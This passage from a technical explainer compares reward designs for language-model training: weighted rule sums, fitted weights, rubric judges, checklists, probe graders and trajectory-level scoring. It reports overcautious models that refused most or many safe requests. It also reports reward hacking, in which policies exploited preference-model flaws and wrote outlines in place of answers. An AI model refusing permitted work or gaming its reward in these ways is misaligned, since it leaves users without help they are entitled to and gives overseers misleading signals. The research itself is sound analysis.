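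Fitting doesn't remove every form of dilution. Suppose nine pairs in ten need a weight of 2.5 and the tenth needs 5. Between those values, only the tenth pair pushes the weight up, with a gradient of 0.1. Mu and colleagues also used weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. At their setting of 0.05, the usual form of weight decay would pull a weight of 2.5 down with a strength of 0.125. That is stronger than the upward push of 0.1, so the weight would stay at 2.5 and the tenth pair would remain misranked. They checked that weight decay didn't raise the overall error rate, but a problem with a few unusual pairs may not show up in an overall rate.

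A high preference score can still compensate for a low rule score. In the example with malicious code, the refusal leads by one point. If training teaches the policy to write code that the preference model scores at 3.5 instead of 2, the code will again score higher than the refusal, because the weights are only right for responses like those used to fit them.

### Fewer unnecessary refusals

For the main comparison, Mu and colleagues trained large models with PPO on three different rewards. The human-feedback baseline used a preference model whose data included safety comparisons by experienced annotators. Researchers who knew the policy but not which model had written each response then judged the results:

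| Reward | Avoided unsafe content | Answered safe requests | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human feedback with safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness preferences plus fitted rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The fitted rules did best overall, but they led the helpfulness-only model by only 1.3 points. The two scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The benefit was clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. There, the share of responses without unsafe content was 69.3% with helpfulness preferences only, 96.0% with fitted rules and 99.8% with human feedback.

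The human-feedback baseline shows how a learned preference can fail when comparisons are missing. The first version refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data included a refusal that annotators had ranked low, so the preference model had seen about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It gave unnecessary refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. Safety comparisons made up only about 1% of its training data, but that was enough to cause the excessive refusals. The researchers then added refusals to the data as bad examples, and the figures in the table come from this corrected version.

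### From no ideal refusals to most

The ablations, on a smaller model, are more informative about rare behaviour. An ideal refusal had to contain a short apology and a statement that the model can't comply, with no additional content, judgement or other flaws. After supervised training on helpful examples alone, the share of ideal refusals was 0.0%. The table shows the results after reinforcement learning. (The source's appendix appears to swap the headings of the last two columns for these rows, so the table follows the main text.)

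| Training | Ideal refusals | Avoided unsafe content | Answered safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 0.0% | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| The same, after imitating ideal responses | 0.0% | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Fitted rules added, without imitation | 61.7% | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| Fitted rules added, after imitation | 76.7% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Fitted rules without the preference score on safety prompts | 74.4% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
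| Hand-set weights | 2.9% | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Hand-set weights times ten | 67.5% | 98.6% | 87.7% |
| Human feedback with safety comparisons | 93.8% | 99.3% | 75.3% |

A weighted sum can therefore teach a behaviour that was almost absent at the start, even without examples to imitate. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that rare behaviours are always diluted. However, an ideal refusal combines simpler properties, and the starting model probably showed some of them separately. The reward could then increase with partial progress, which isn't possible for a single yes-or-no behaviour such as the running example's heavy rule.

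Training on ideal responses raised the share of ideal refusals to 56.2%, but reinforcement learning with only the helpfulness preferences then brought it back to zero.

The size of the weights also had a large effect. The hand-set weights gave an ideal response 1 point, one with small flaws in style a third of a point and one with disallowed content −1. An ideal refusal therefore scored only two thirds of a point more than a slightly flawed one, a difference the preference score could easily outweigh. Multiplying the weights by ten increased the difference to 6.7 points, and ideal refusals rose from 2.9% to 67.5%. Liu and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they changed the weight of their length reward. The fitted weights did better still and led to fewer unnecessary refusals, but they also covered individual propositions, while the hand-set weights covered only the five classes.

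Training on human feedback produced the best refusal style, but the model also refused a quarter of safe requests. A preference model need not dilute a behaviour that annotators see often and rank consistently. When the researchers cut the safety data to 518 labelled responses, the same number they had used to tune the rule grader, ideal refusals fell to 1.2%. Adding the fitted rules to the full human-feedback model produced 83.5% ideal refusals, and the model answered 91.7% of safe requests, so combining the two signals could correct errors in each.

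Sympathetic refusals had a poor style under the default settings, when their prompts were about a quarter as common as prompts for safe requests. Training on more of these prompts, so that the two types were about equally common, improved the style without adding weight or harming the other safety measures.

All these results depended on a capable grader. Average accuracy on the propositions rose from 44% with the smallest of four graders to 94% with the largest. Mu and colleagues also caution that the method suits behaviours that are easy to state and check, and that rules for a good essay would be harder to write.

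### Choosing five rules for each comparison

A developer can use rule scores to label comparisons and train a preference model on the labels, instead of adding the scores to the reward. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* with a pool of 100 safety rules, but applied only five to each pair of responses.

For each pair of responses, they chose the five rules on which the scores differed most, after adding a bonus for relevance to the prompt. They labelled the response with the higher average score on those five rules as preferred. To avoid scoring all 100 rules every time, they trained a small model on 63,000 pairs to predict which five to use. They then fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model on 1,000 newly labelled pairs, using the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

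This selection can keep many small differences from outweighing a large one. Suppose response $A$ scores 0.9 higher on one rule and response $B$ scores 0.05 higher on each of twenty others. If all the rules count, $B$ wins by 1.0 to 0.9. If only the five largest differences count, $A$ wins by 0.9 to 0.2. When the small differences are mostly grading noise, $A$ is the better choice.

It offers less protection in the running example, where every score is 0 or 1. If two responses differ on the heavy rule, they also differ on about five light rules on average, and all the differences are the same size. The heavy rule then has no priority in the selection and, if chosen, counts as one vote among five. Li and colleagues prove that choosing the largest differences gives the most information about the true preference, but their proof assumes that a rule's vote is more reliable when the difference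 is larger, and it does not account for how much a rule matters to the developer.

The reward model ranked 95.1% of pairs correctly on RewardBench's safety tasks, up from 92.7% before this training. It scored 93.9% when the labels came from the average of all 100 rules. Most of the gain over that average came from questions that a model should refuse to answer, where accuracy rose from 81.6% to 91.2%. On prompts that only sound dangerous, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.2%. Choosing rules by their differences apparently made the reward model more cautious.

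The same thing happened when Li and colleagues relabelled pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. With 5,000 pairs, overall accuracy was 93.7% with the new labels and 91.2% with the human labels, but the human labels did better on prompts that only sound dangerous (94.0% against 89.6%).

There is less evidence about trained policies. PPO with the new reward model raised the average score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, from 54.2 to 56.8 for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 76.7 to 77.4 for a 3-billion-parameter model. No run used a different reward model for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the choice of rules contributed. The tests measured average safety, and none tracked a behaviour that the policy rarely showed.

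### Rules extracted from preferences

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, worked in the other direction and derived rules from comparisons. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 256 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and asked it to explain why the preferred response was better. DeepSeek-R1 then turned its reasoning into general rules and merged the duplicates, leaving 25. During training, a smaller language model judged each response on every rule. The reward was

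$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)+10\,\frac{\text{rules met}}{25}-7.5,$$

where $r$ is the score from an ordinary preference model. Every rule was therefore worth 0.4 points. The constant 7.5 makes no difference in GRPO.

One of the 25 rules closely matches the heavily weighted rule in the running example: "Indicate confidence levels while acknowledging uncertainty and limitations when appropriate." It carried no more weight than rules about formatting or tone. Wang and Xiong had also removed every training pair in which either response contained the word "confidence", so their preference model had less evidence than usual about statements of confidence.

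Each group had only two responses. At that size, GRPO ignores how far apart the rewards are, so a rule can affect the update only by changing which response scores higher. If a behaviour appears in 1% of responses, only about 2% of groups would contain one response with it and one without.

Adding rules improved overall quality. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to general instructions and adjusts for length, the Llama-3-8B model trained with rules beat GPT-4 Turbo in 21.6% of comparisons. Without rules, the same training reached 15.1%, or 16.8% with settings chosen to limit length. The gain was smaller on UltraFeedback prompts, where the model beat the supervised starting model 77.2% of the time with rules and 75.9% without them. In longer training, standard GRPO's win rate on UltraFeedback declined while the rate with rules stayed high, which suggests that the rules made it harder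 to exploit the preference model's flaws. But these checks used only 128 prompts.

The rules may not account for most of the improvement. The judge passed a response on a rule only if the response was also concise, so a long-winded response could fail all 25 rules and lose 10 points. Conciseness therefore influenced the rule reward far more than any of the listed rules did. In one ablation, the researchers removed the multiplication by ten, and in another they also removed the conciseness requirement. In both, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell to between 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than training without rules.

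Average scores rose on all 25 rules during training, including the one about confidence. This is weak evidence that the model learned to state its confidence, since shorter answers would raise every score. The judge also counted a rule as met when it didn't apply to the prompt, so a behaviour that is only sometimes appropriate could score well without appearing in the responses.

### Ratings and comparisons in one reward model

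Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one reward model on both kinds of data. A shared language model turns each response into a list of numbers. One output layer, or head, converts these numbers into an overall score $r$, and another converts them into ratings $q$ on separate attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The training loss adds the usual comparison loss to the squared error of the ratings:

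$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert q(x,y)-a\rVert^2\big].$$

Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses, and $a$ contains the correct ratings. The comparisons and ratings don't need to cover the same responses. The reward can be the overall score, the mean of the attribute ratings, or the average of the two.

Adding ratings improved the overall head, which was trained on comparisons, and adding comparisons improved the attribute head, which was trained on ratings. With Gemma 2B as the base and 40,000 comparisons, adding ratings raised the overall head's average accuracy on RewardBench from 64.2% to 71.0%, mostly because accuracy on safety tasks rose from 66.2% to 81.1%. With Mistral 7B, adding comparisons raised the attribute head's accuracy from 66.0% to 79.9%. In another test, a small network learned from comparisons how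 to weight the attributes for each prompt. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model reached 89.0%, about the same as the 88.8% reached by an earlier 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings.

Adding the scores of two separately trained models was less reliable. In one experiment, the researchers took prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. They generated up to 405 responses to each prompt, picked the one with the highest reward and had a stronger reward model judge it. The added scores did worse than the overall preference model alone because the weak attribute model degraded the total. They did better as the reward for PPO, but the jointly trained model beat them in both tests.

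A theorem by Zhang and colleagues explains why the overall score might be enough after joint training. Under certain conditions, including that overall preference and the total of the ratings tend to rise together, there are constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ such that

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k(x,y)\;\ge\; c\,r(x,y)-\varepsilon.$$

A high overall score therefore guarantees a certain average rating, but the rating for any single attribute can still be low. For example, ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0 have the same average as five ratings of 3.2.

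Joint training also has a problem with rare behaviour, which the experiments could not reveal because they measured average quality. Suppose the attributes were the eleven rules in the running example. A model that predicts 0.01 for the heavy rule on every response has an average squared error of 0.0099. Always predicting 0.5 for a light rule gives an error of 0.25. These are the variances that limited each rule's growth in the weighted sum. Training the shared part of the model to recognise a light rule can therefore reduce the error about 25 times as much as training it to recognise the heavy one, unless the developer adds more examples of the heavy behaviour or gives its errors more weight.

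In the reinforcement learning tests, rewarding only the overall score worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute ratings. The reward model used to evaluate these tests also gave a single overall score, so a policy could have become worse on one attribute without the results showing it.

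## Is one overall judgement better than separate judgements?

A grader can also read the whole rubric and give the response a single score. It could then treat failing a heavily weighted rule as decisive without anyone designing a gate or fitting a weight. But the score doesn't show which rules the grader considered, so a developer can't easily tell whether it treated that failure as decisive.

### One score for the whole rubric

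Gunjal and colleagues compared this kind of overall judgement with a weighted sum. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts, with 16 responses per prompt. A language model wrote a rubric for each prompt, with 7.5 rules on average, and labelled each rule as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

GPT-4o-mini graded the responses in both conditions. For the weighted sum, it judged each rule separately, and the labels became weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. For the overall judgement, it saw all the labelled rules at once and rated the response from 1 to 10.

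The researchers tested the medical models on HealthBench and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They call the overall judgement the strongest method, but they plot its lead over the weighted sum without giving a figure. The gains they state, up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, are relative to a grader that rated responses without a rubric.

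The lead may be due to chance. On GPQA-Diamond, the error bars come from testing each trained model ten times, so they leave out differences between training runs. Those differences could give either method a lead of a point or two. Two of the paper's tables include what appears to be the same setup, which scores 35.9% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations in one table and 37.2% in the other.

Having a rubric mattered much more. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on HealthBench prompts, it scored 23.9% with a grader that had no rubric, 31.7% with one that compared responses with a reference answer, and 35.9% with one that gave a single score based on a rubric. Using the rubric therefore raised the score by about 12 points compared with having no rubric.

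The importance labels made no clear difference. The model scored 37.2% with them and 38.8% without them. One possible reason is that the grader's instructions required a lower score for a response that violates multiple rules. This encourages the grader to count violations, and the instructions included no requirement that one essential rule outweigh several optional ones.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives stronger evidence for overall judgement, because its whole-list control used the same rules and training algorithm as the weighted sum but lost less appropriateness. This result is about the quality of whole answers, so it doesn't show whether the model learned one particular rule.

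### How much does an overall verdict reveal about one rule?

Motwani and colleagues make the theoretical case for separate judgements with a theorem they call criterion dilution. It applies to a judge that compares two responses. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in quality between the responses on one rule. A dedicated judge, which considers only that rule, prefers the first response with probability

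$$p_{\text{ded}}=\sigma(\kappa\Delta),$$

where $\kappa$ measures how sharply the judge's choices respond to differences in quality. An overall judge considers all the rules. If the rule has a share $a$ of the overall verdict, and $Z$ is the combined contribution of the other rules, the probability is

$$p_{\text{all}}=\sigma\big(\kappa(a\Delta+Z)\big).$$

Fisher information measures how much one verdict reveals about $\Delta$. For a verdict that favours the first response with probability $p$, it is

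$$I=\frac{(dp/d\Delta)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

A verdict gives a lot of information about $\Delta$ when a small change in $\Delta$ noticeably changes the probability of that verdict. If a verdict gives half as much information, estimating $\Delta$ equally well takes twice as many repetitions.

The logistic function has a slope of $p(1-p)$. For the dedicated judge, $dp/d\Delta$ is therefore $\kappa\,p_{\text{ded}}(1-p_{\text{ded}})$. For the overall judge it is $a\kappa\,p_{\text{all}}(1-p_{\text{all}})$, with the extra factor $a$ because only that share of the difference enters the verdict. Squaring these slopes and dividing by the variances gives

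$$\frac{I_{\text{all}}}{I_{\text{ded}}}=a^2\,\frac{p_{\text{all}}(1-p_{\text{all}})}{p_{\text{ded}}(1-p_{\text{ded}})}.$$

If both probabilities are close to 50%, the fraction is close to 1 and the ratio is about $a^2$. When both are between 10% and 90%, the ratio is between 0.36 and 2.8 times $a^2$.

In the running example, the heavy rule has 5 of the 15 points. If its share of the overall verdict is also a third, one overall comparison gives about 1/9 as much information about the heavy rule as a dedicated comparison does. For a light rule, with a share of 1/15, the fraction is 1/225.

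Separate comparisons therefore help the light rules most. Judging a pair separately on all eleven rules takes eleven verdicts, one of which is about the heavy rule. Eleven independent overall verdicts on the same pair would give slightly more information about the heavy rule (11/9 as much), but only about 5% as much about a light rule. A developer who cares mainly about the heavy rule would do better to spend the whole budget on comparisons for that rule alone.

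These figures make the overall judge look better than it is, as Motwani and colleagues point out, because the calculation treats $Z$ as known. In practice, the training algorithm receives only which response won, not whether the heavy rule or the other rules decided the verdict.

The theorem concerns information per comparison, not the final behaviour of a trained model. Information here means how precisely the size of a difference can be estimated from a verdict, which matters little for a rule that one response clearly meets and the other clearly fails. Suppose $\kappa\Delta=6$ for the heavy rule, so a dedicated judge picks the right response 99.8% of the time. If the responses are equal on the light rules, an overall judge picks it 88% of the time. By the formula, the overall verdict then carries 4.7 times as much information as the dedicated one, because an almost certain verdict tells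 us little about the size of the difference. A developer who only wants to know which response met the rule would still prefer the dedicated judge.

### Comparing responses one rule at a time

Motwani and colleagues based a training method on separate comparisons. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. For each prompt, the judge compares the eight responses in pairs on one rule at a time. A response's score on rule $m$ is its share of wins against the other seven:

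$$R^{(m)}(y_i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf 1[y_i\text{ beats }y_j\text{ on rule }m].$$

Training starts with one rule, which is to follow the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest rule has half the total weight, and the earlier rules share the other half equally. The reward is still a weighted sum, in this case of win rates.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons.

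The main alternative in the study was a version of Gunjal and colleagues' method in which the judge gives one score based on the whole rubric. The models were tested on FictionBench, a set of writing prompts, with GPT-5.2 judging the responses. The model trained with a single score beat the starting model 57.5% of the time, while the model trained with separate comparisons beat it 73.9% of the time. When the two trained models were compared directly, the one trained with separate comparisons won 71.4% of the time. The human annotators didn't compare these two methods.

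Motwani and colleagues also trained models on a single rule for 200 steps. Performance on the rule improved throughout, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. A dedicated signal can therefore teach a rule, but the other rules need to stay in the reward.

### Which change made the difference?

This method differs from giving one score for the whole rubric in that it uses pairwise comparisons, introduces the rules gradually and judges them separately. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each version's stories to the starting model's on two benchmarks, FictionBench and Creative Writing v3.

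| Training reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| All rules from the start, one score per response | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| The same, with some rules dropped at random | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| All rules from the start, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Rules introduced gradually, scores instead of comparisons | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Rules introduced gradually, pairwise, no extra weight on the newest | 72.1% | 66.1% |
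| Full method | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Most of the gain on FictionBench came from comparing responses instead of scoring them. Pairwise comparisons added 12 points when all the rules were present from the start and 18 when they were introduced gradually. Gradual introduction added about 4 points with pairwise comparisons and nothing with scores. Extra weight on the newest rule made a difference of 2 or 3 points.

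Differences of this size are hard to interpret because the order in which rules are introduced can also change the win rate. When Motwani and colleagues introduced the same rules in three random orders, the win rates on Creative Writing v3 were 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%. The lowest was well below the result for one score per response. On FictionBench, all three orders did at least as well as the original.

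The pattern was different for medical conversations. With 13 general rules, the HealthBench score rose by 8.3% with one score for the whole rubric, 13.4% with gradually introduced rules and no pairwise comparisons, and 14.6% with the full method. Motwani and colleagues suggest that pairwise comparisons help less here because medical rules, such as listing the side effects of a treatment, are easier to score directly than the quality of a plot.

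The experiments support pairwise comparisons for fiction and gradual introduction for medicine. They don't test the theorem's main claim, because no version changed only whether the judge considered the rules separately or together.

One of the medical rules, that the response should express appropriate uncertainty, closely resembles the running example's heavy rule. It had half the total weight for 50 steps, dropped to 1/14 when the next rule was added, and ended at 1/24. Its weight depended entirely on its place in the order in which rules were added. To keep a rule heavy, a developer using this method would have to add it last or set its weight by hand.

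Pairwise grading adds little for a rule that responses either meet or fail. If a tie counts as half a win, meeting such a rule raises a response's win rate by 50 percentage points, however many of the others meet it. The win rate is therefore the ordinary score on a different scale. In the running example, giving the heavy rule half the total weight makes it ten times as heavy as a light rule. The light rules would still grow 2.5 times as fast as the heavy one at first, down from five times under the original weights.

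Forced choices could also add noise. In 92% of groups no response meets the heavy rule, yet the judge still has to pick a winner for every pair. If it chose at random, the resulting differences in reward would be about twice as large as those from all ten light rules together. This noise would average out over many groups, but it would slow learning.

On the other hand, a judge that ranks a vague mention of doubt above no mention could reward a first step towards the behaviour, whereas a yes-or-no grader would fail every response. Motwani and colleagues' results for fiction suggest that such differences of degree can be useful, but their rules did not target rare behaviours.

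Separate comparisons also require many more verdicts. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so 13 rules require 364 verdicts per prompt, compared with eight when the judge gives each response one score.

### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared separate verdicts with several kinds of overall judgement. They collected 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. For each instruction, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct used responses of varying quality to write a checklist of the ways a response could fail, and weighted each item's importance from 0 to 100.

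The same model then scored two responses on every item, 25 times each, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a short program could check an item, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. They treated the response with the higher weighted average of item scores as the better one. They kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO.

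For comparison, they labelled pairs with two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. IFEval tests constraints that a program can check, and the table shows the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint. InFoBench tests more open-ended requirements and reports the share that the model met.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench |
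|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5% | 78.1% |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0% | 82.0% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2% | 83.5% |
| Same judge, one overall score | 68.9% | 76.1% |
| Same judge, four general qualities | 69.1% | 80.0% |
| Same judge, checklist | 72.6% | 84.1% |

On IFEval, a strict measure, the checklist only kept the model's score level, while every other method lowered it. The checklist's lead over ArmoRM on InFoBench is small, and the Skywork reward model did much better than the checklist on AlpacaEval's general instructions. The paper's title is therefore too general, because checklists worked better for following specific instructions but not for everything people prefer in an answer.

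The comparison with the same judge is the most informative because both methods also used the same number of scores per question. The checklist beat the single overall score by 3.7 points on IFEval and 8.0 on InFoBench. But the judge never saw the checklist when it gave the overall score, so some of the gain may come from having written requirements at all, as in Gunjal and colleagues' study, rather than from scoring them separately.

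Separate items also had a weakness that an overall judgement might have avoided. In early experiments, some models learned to write an outline of the answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding what was in effect an overall judgement to every checklist. This item had the maximum weight of 100 and covered whether the response addressed the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable style.

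### What a preference leaves out

The checklist method scores every item, but DPO trains only on which response in each pair won. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that reducing the scores to a preference loses information. A developer who has verdicts on every rule for two responses can use the weights to work out which one is preferred, but can't tell from the preference alone which rules either response met.

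Two pairs from the running example illustrate this:

| Pair | Response A | Response B | Score | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy rule and two light rules | Six light rules | 7 to 6 | A |
| 2 | Eight light rules | Heavy rule and two light rules | 8 to 7 | A |

Both pairs have the same label, but A wins the first because of the heavy rule and the second despite failing it. If the separate verdicts were saved, a developer who decided that the heavy rule should be worth 25 points could recalculate both labels without grading the responses again, and the second would change to B. A developer who had only the labels would have to ask for new comparisons.

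Keeping separate verdicts doesn't guarantee that training will use them. GRPO uses only their total, which causes the loss of information that Yazdani and colleagues described.

### Cheaper separate verdicts

Xie and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed to grade every rule. Small models are poor at stating whether a response meets a rule, but their internal activations may still contain the answer. The researchers gave a small model the prompt, the response and one rule, then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict GPT-4o's verdict from the activations. They left the small model unchanged.

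They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' science rubrics, using probes on models of four sizes as graders, and compared the probes with an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. They measured each grader's agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of responses by averaging the F1 scores for met and failed rules, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o also scored the trained policies, which had started at 0.232 before training.

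| Grader | Agreement with GPT-4o | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe produced the best policy and needed 2.3 hours of grading time, compared with 25 hours for the written verdicts. Its training labels cost about $2.43. Separate verdicts therefore don't have to be slow or expensive, at least for rubrics like these.

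The larger probes agreed with GPT-4o more often but produced worse policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that these probes scored too many responses near the extremes, which left GRPO smaller score differences within each group to learn from.

They also compared the 1.7B probe with Rubric-RM, a model that reads a rubric and picks the better of two responses. On the science data, preferences calculated from the probe's separate verdicts matched GPT-4o's in 88.8% of pairs. Rubric-RM's best result was 67.0%, counting only answers in a readable format. The comparison favours the probe because it learned from GPT-4o's verdicts on similar responses.

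A rare behaviour would be a harder test. The 1.7B probe was trained on 500 responses, and at a rate of 1% only about five would meet the running example's heavy rule. The probe can learn from other rules what meeting a requirement looks like, because the rule's text is part of its input. A probe trained on science rubrics also worked fairly well on medical ones, with an F1 score of 0.72 compared with 0.75 on science. A developer would still need to check the probe on deliberately written examples of the rare behaviour.

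### Keeping the heavy rule visible

An overall judge can protect a heavily weighted rule better than a weighted sum can, if the judge's instructions state the priority. For example, a developer could tell the judge to give at most 5 out of 10 to a response that should have stated how sure the model is but didn't. This cap is a kind of gate, with the advantage that the judge can ignore the rule when it doesn't apply, as when a prompt asks for a poem.

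The developer then has to check that the judge follows the instruction. One way is to add or remove only the statement of confidence in a response and see how much the score changes. If a judge applied the running example's weights exactly on a scale from 1 to 10, the heavy rule would be worth 3 points and a light rule 0.6. If the heavy rule changed the score by only half a point, the judge itself would be diluting it, and changing the weight in the rubric might not help.

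Separate verdicts make it easier to notice when a model is neglecting a rule. During training, the developer would see the pass rates of the lightly weighted rules rise while the heavily weighted rule's stayed near 1%, a difference that a single overall score would hide. The developer could then increase that rule's weight, add a gate or provide examples.

A compromise would be to judge the heavy rule separately and give the ten light rules one overall score. This takes two verdicts per response instead of eleven, and the developer keeps control of the heavy rule's weight. Only the light rules lose information, which matters less if none of them is important on its own. The studies above did not test this. It also wouldn't help in a group where no response states its confidence, because neither kind of judge would have an example to reward.

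## What changes when a whole trajectory is judged or predicted?

The running example has so far involved single responses. For a long conversation, or a task that takes many actions, the developer must also decide when to score. A trajectory is everything the model does in one such conversation or task. The developer can score each step and add up the results, or judge the whole trajectory once at the end. The developer can also train the model to predict trajectories from their scores, then ask it for a trajectory with a high score.

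### Twenty style points against five

In a conversation of 20 turns, a style rule with a weight of 1 can earn 20 points if the grader checks it at every turn. A second rule, which requires the model to state how sure it is of its main claim, has a weight of 5 but can earn only 5 points, because the model needs to do this only once and the grader checks it once. If the grader instead judges each rule once for the whole conversation, the style rule can earn 1 point and the second rule 5, which matches their weights.

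The effect on the reward's variance is even larger. The table is for a hypothetical case where 1% of conversations meet the heavy rule and the model meets the style rule half the time.

| How the grader scores style | Most points style can earn | Heavy rule's share of reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Once per conversation | 1 | 50% |
| Every turn, with style varying independently between turns | 20 | 5% |
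| Every turn, with the same style throughout | 20 | 0.2% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since a model that is long-winded in its first reply tends to stay that way.

Summing scores across steps also rewards length. Five extra turns in good style add as much reward as following the heavily weighted rule, and a policy can probably learn to prolong a conversation more easily than it can learn a behaviour it almost never shows.

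Dividing only the style points by the number of turns restores the ratio of 1 to 5. Dividing the whole reward would also shrink the heavy rule's 5 points to 0.25, leaving the ratio unchanged. Judging the whole conversation once per rule, as Sparrow's rule model did, avoids the problem but doesn't show which turn was responsible for the verdict.

### Do people add up the steps?

When people compare trajectories, the usual training method assumes that they add up a reward for each step. It puts these sums into the Bradley–Terry formula:

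$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t^A,a_t^A)-\sum_t r(s_t^B,a_t^B)\Big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state before step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action taken at that step. In a conversation, the state is everything said so far and the action is the model's next reply.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people don't compare clips by summed reward. In their simplest example, an agent on a grid loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips sum to −2, so the usual formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, but most people would prefer the first.

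Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the highest it can expect if it first takes action $a$. Then

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

and the probability of preferring $A$ is $\sigma(\text{regret}_B-\text{regret}_A)$. The clip of the agent approaching the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started.

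The same reasoning applies to part of a conversation. Asking the user for a missing fact may earn few points itself, but it makes a good answer possible. Under the regret model, a rater who sees this will prefer the question to a confident guess.

Judging by regret also separates good decisions from lucky ones. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. People who always prefer the larger sum would rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, whether the win is 9 or 11, so their choices don't reveal whether the gamble is worth taking. People who judge by regret would prefer the safe action to either outcome of the gamble when the win is 9.

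Using regret doesn't correct a bad set of weights. If the true reward is the step sum with 20 style points, poor style throughout has a regret of 20 and missing the heavy rule has a regret of 5. For complete trajectories that start in the same state and involve no chance, the regret model makes the same predictions as the sum. The two models differ when people compare parts of trajectories or when chance affects the outcome.

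### The delivery van

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road surface. The participants then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

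Each model's score is the average negative log-probability it gave to people's actual choices, using only choices it had not been fitted to. A coin toss scores 0.69, the sum of rewards scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, so lower is better. The sum gave the actual choice a typical probability of about 54%, compared with 57% for regret. This improvement is modest, and most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained.

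Learning from these preferences worked with both models when there was enough data. With small training sets, the regret model more often produced a nearly optimal policy. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the sum model, which did worse without them than choosing actions at random. However, the participants knew the exact value of every move, whereas someone comparing two medical conversations has no such values to work from.

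### A score that already includes the future

What does training produce if people judge by regret but the developer assumes that they add up rewards? According to Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, the learned function is then the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

This advantage compares an action with the best one available, whereas GRPO's compares a response with its group's average. The best action in any state has an optimal advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. If the learned function is exact, using it as a reward leads to the same best policies as the true reward. An agent can then skip planning and pick the highest-scoring action at each step, because the score already accounts for later consequences. Extra turns earn nothing, since even the best action scores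 0.

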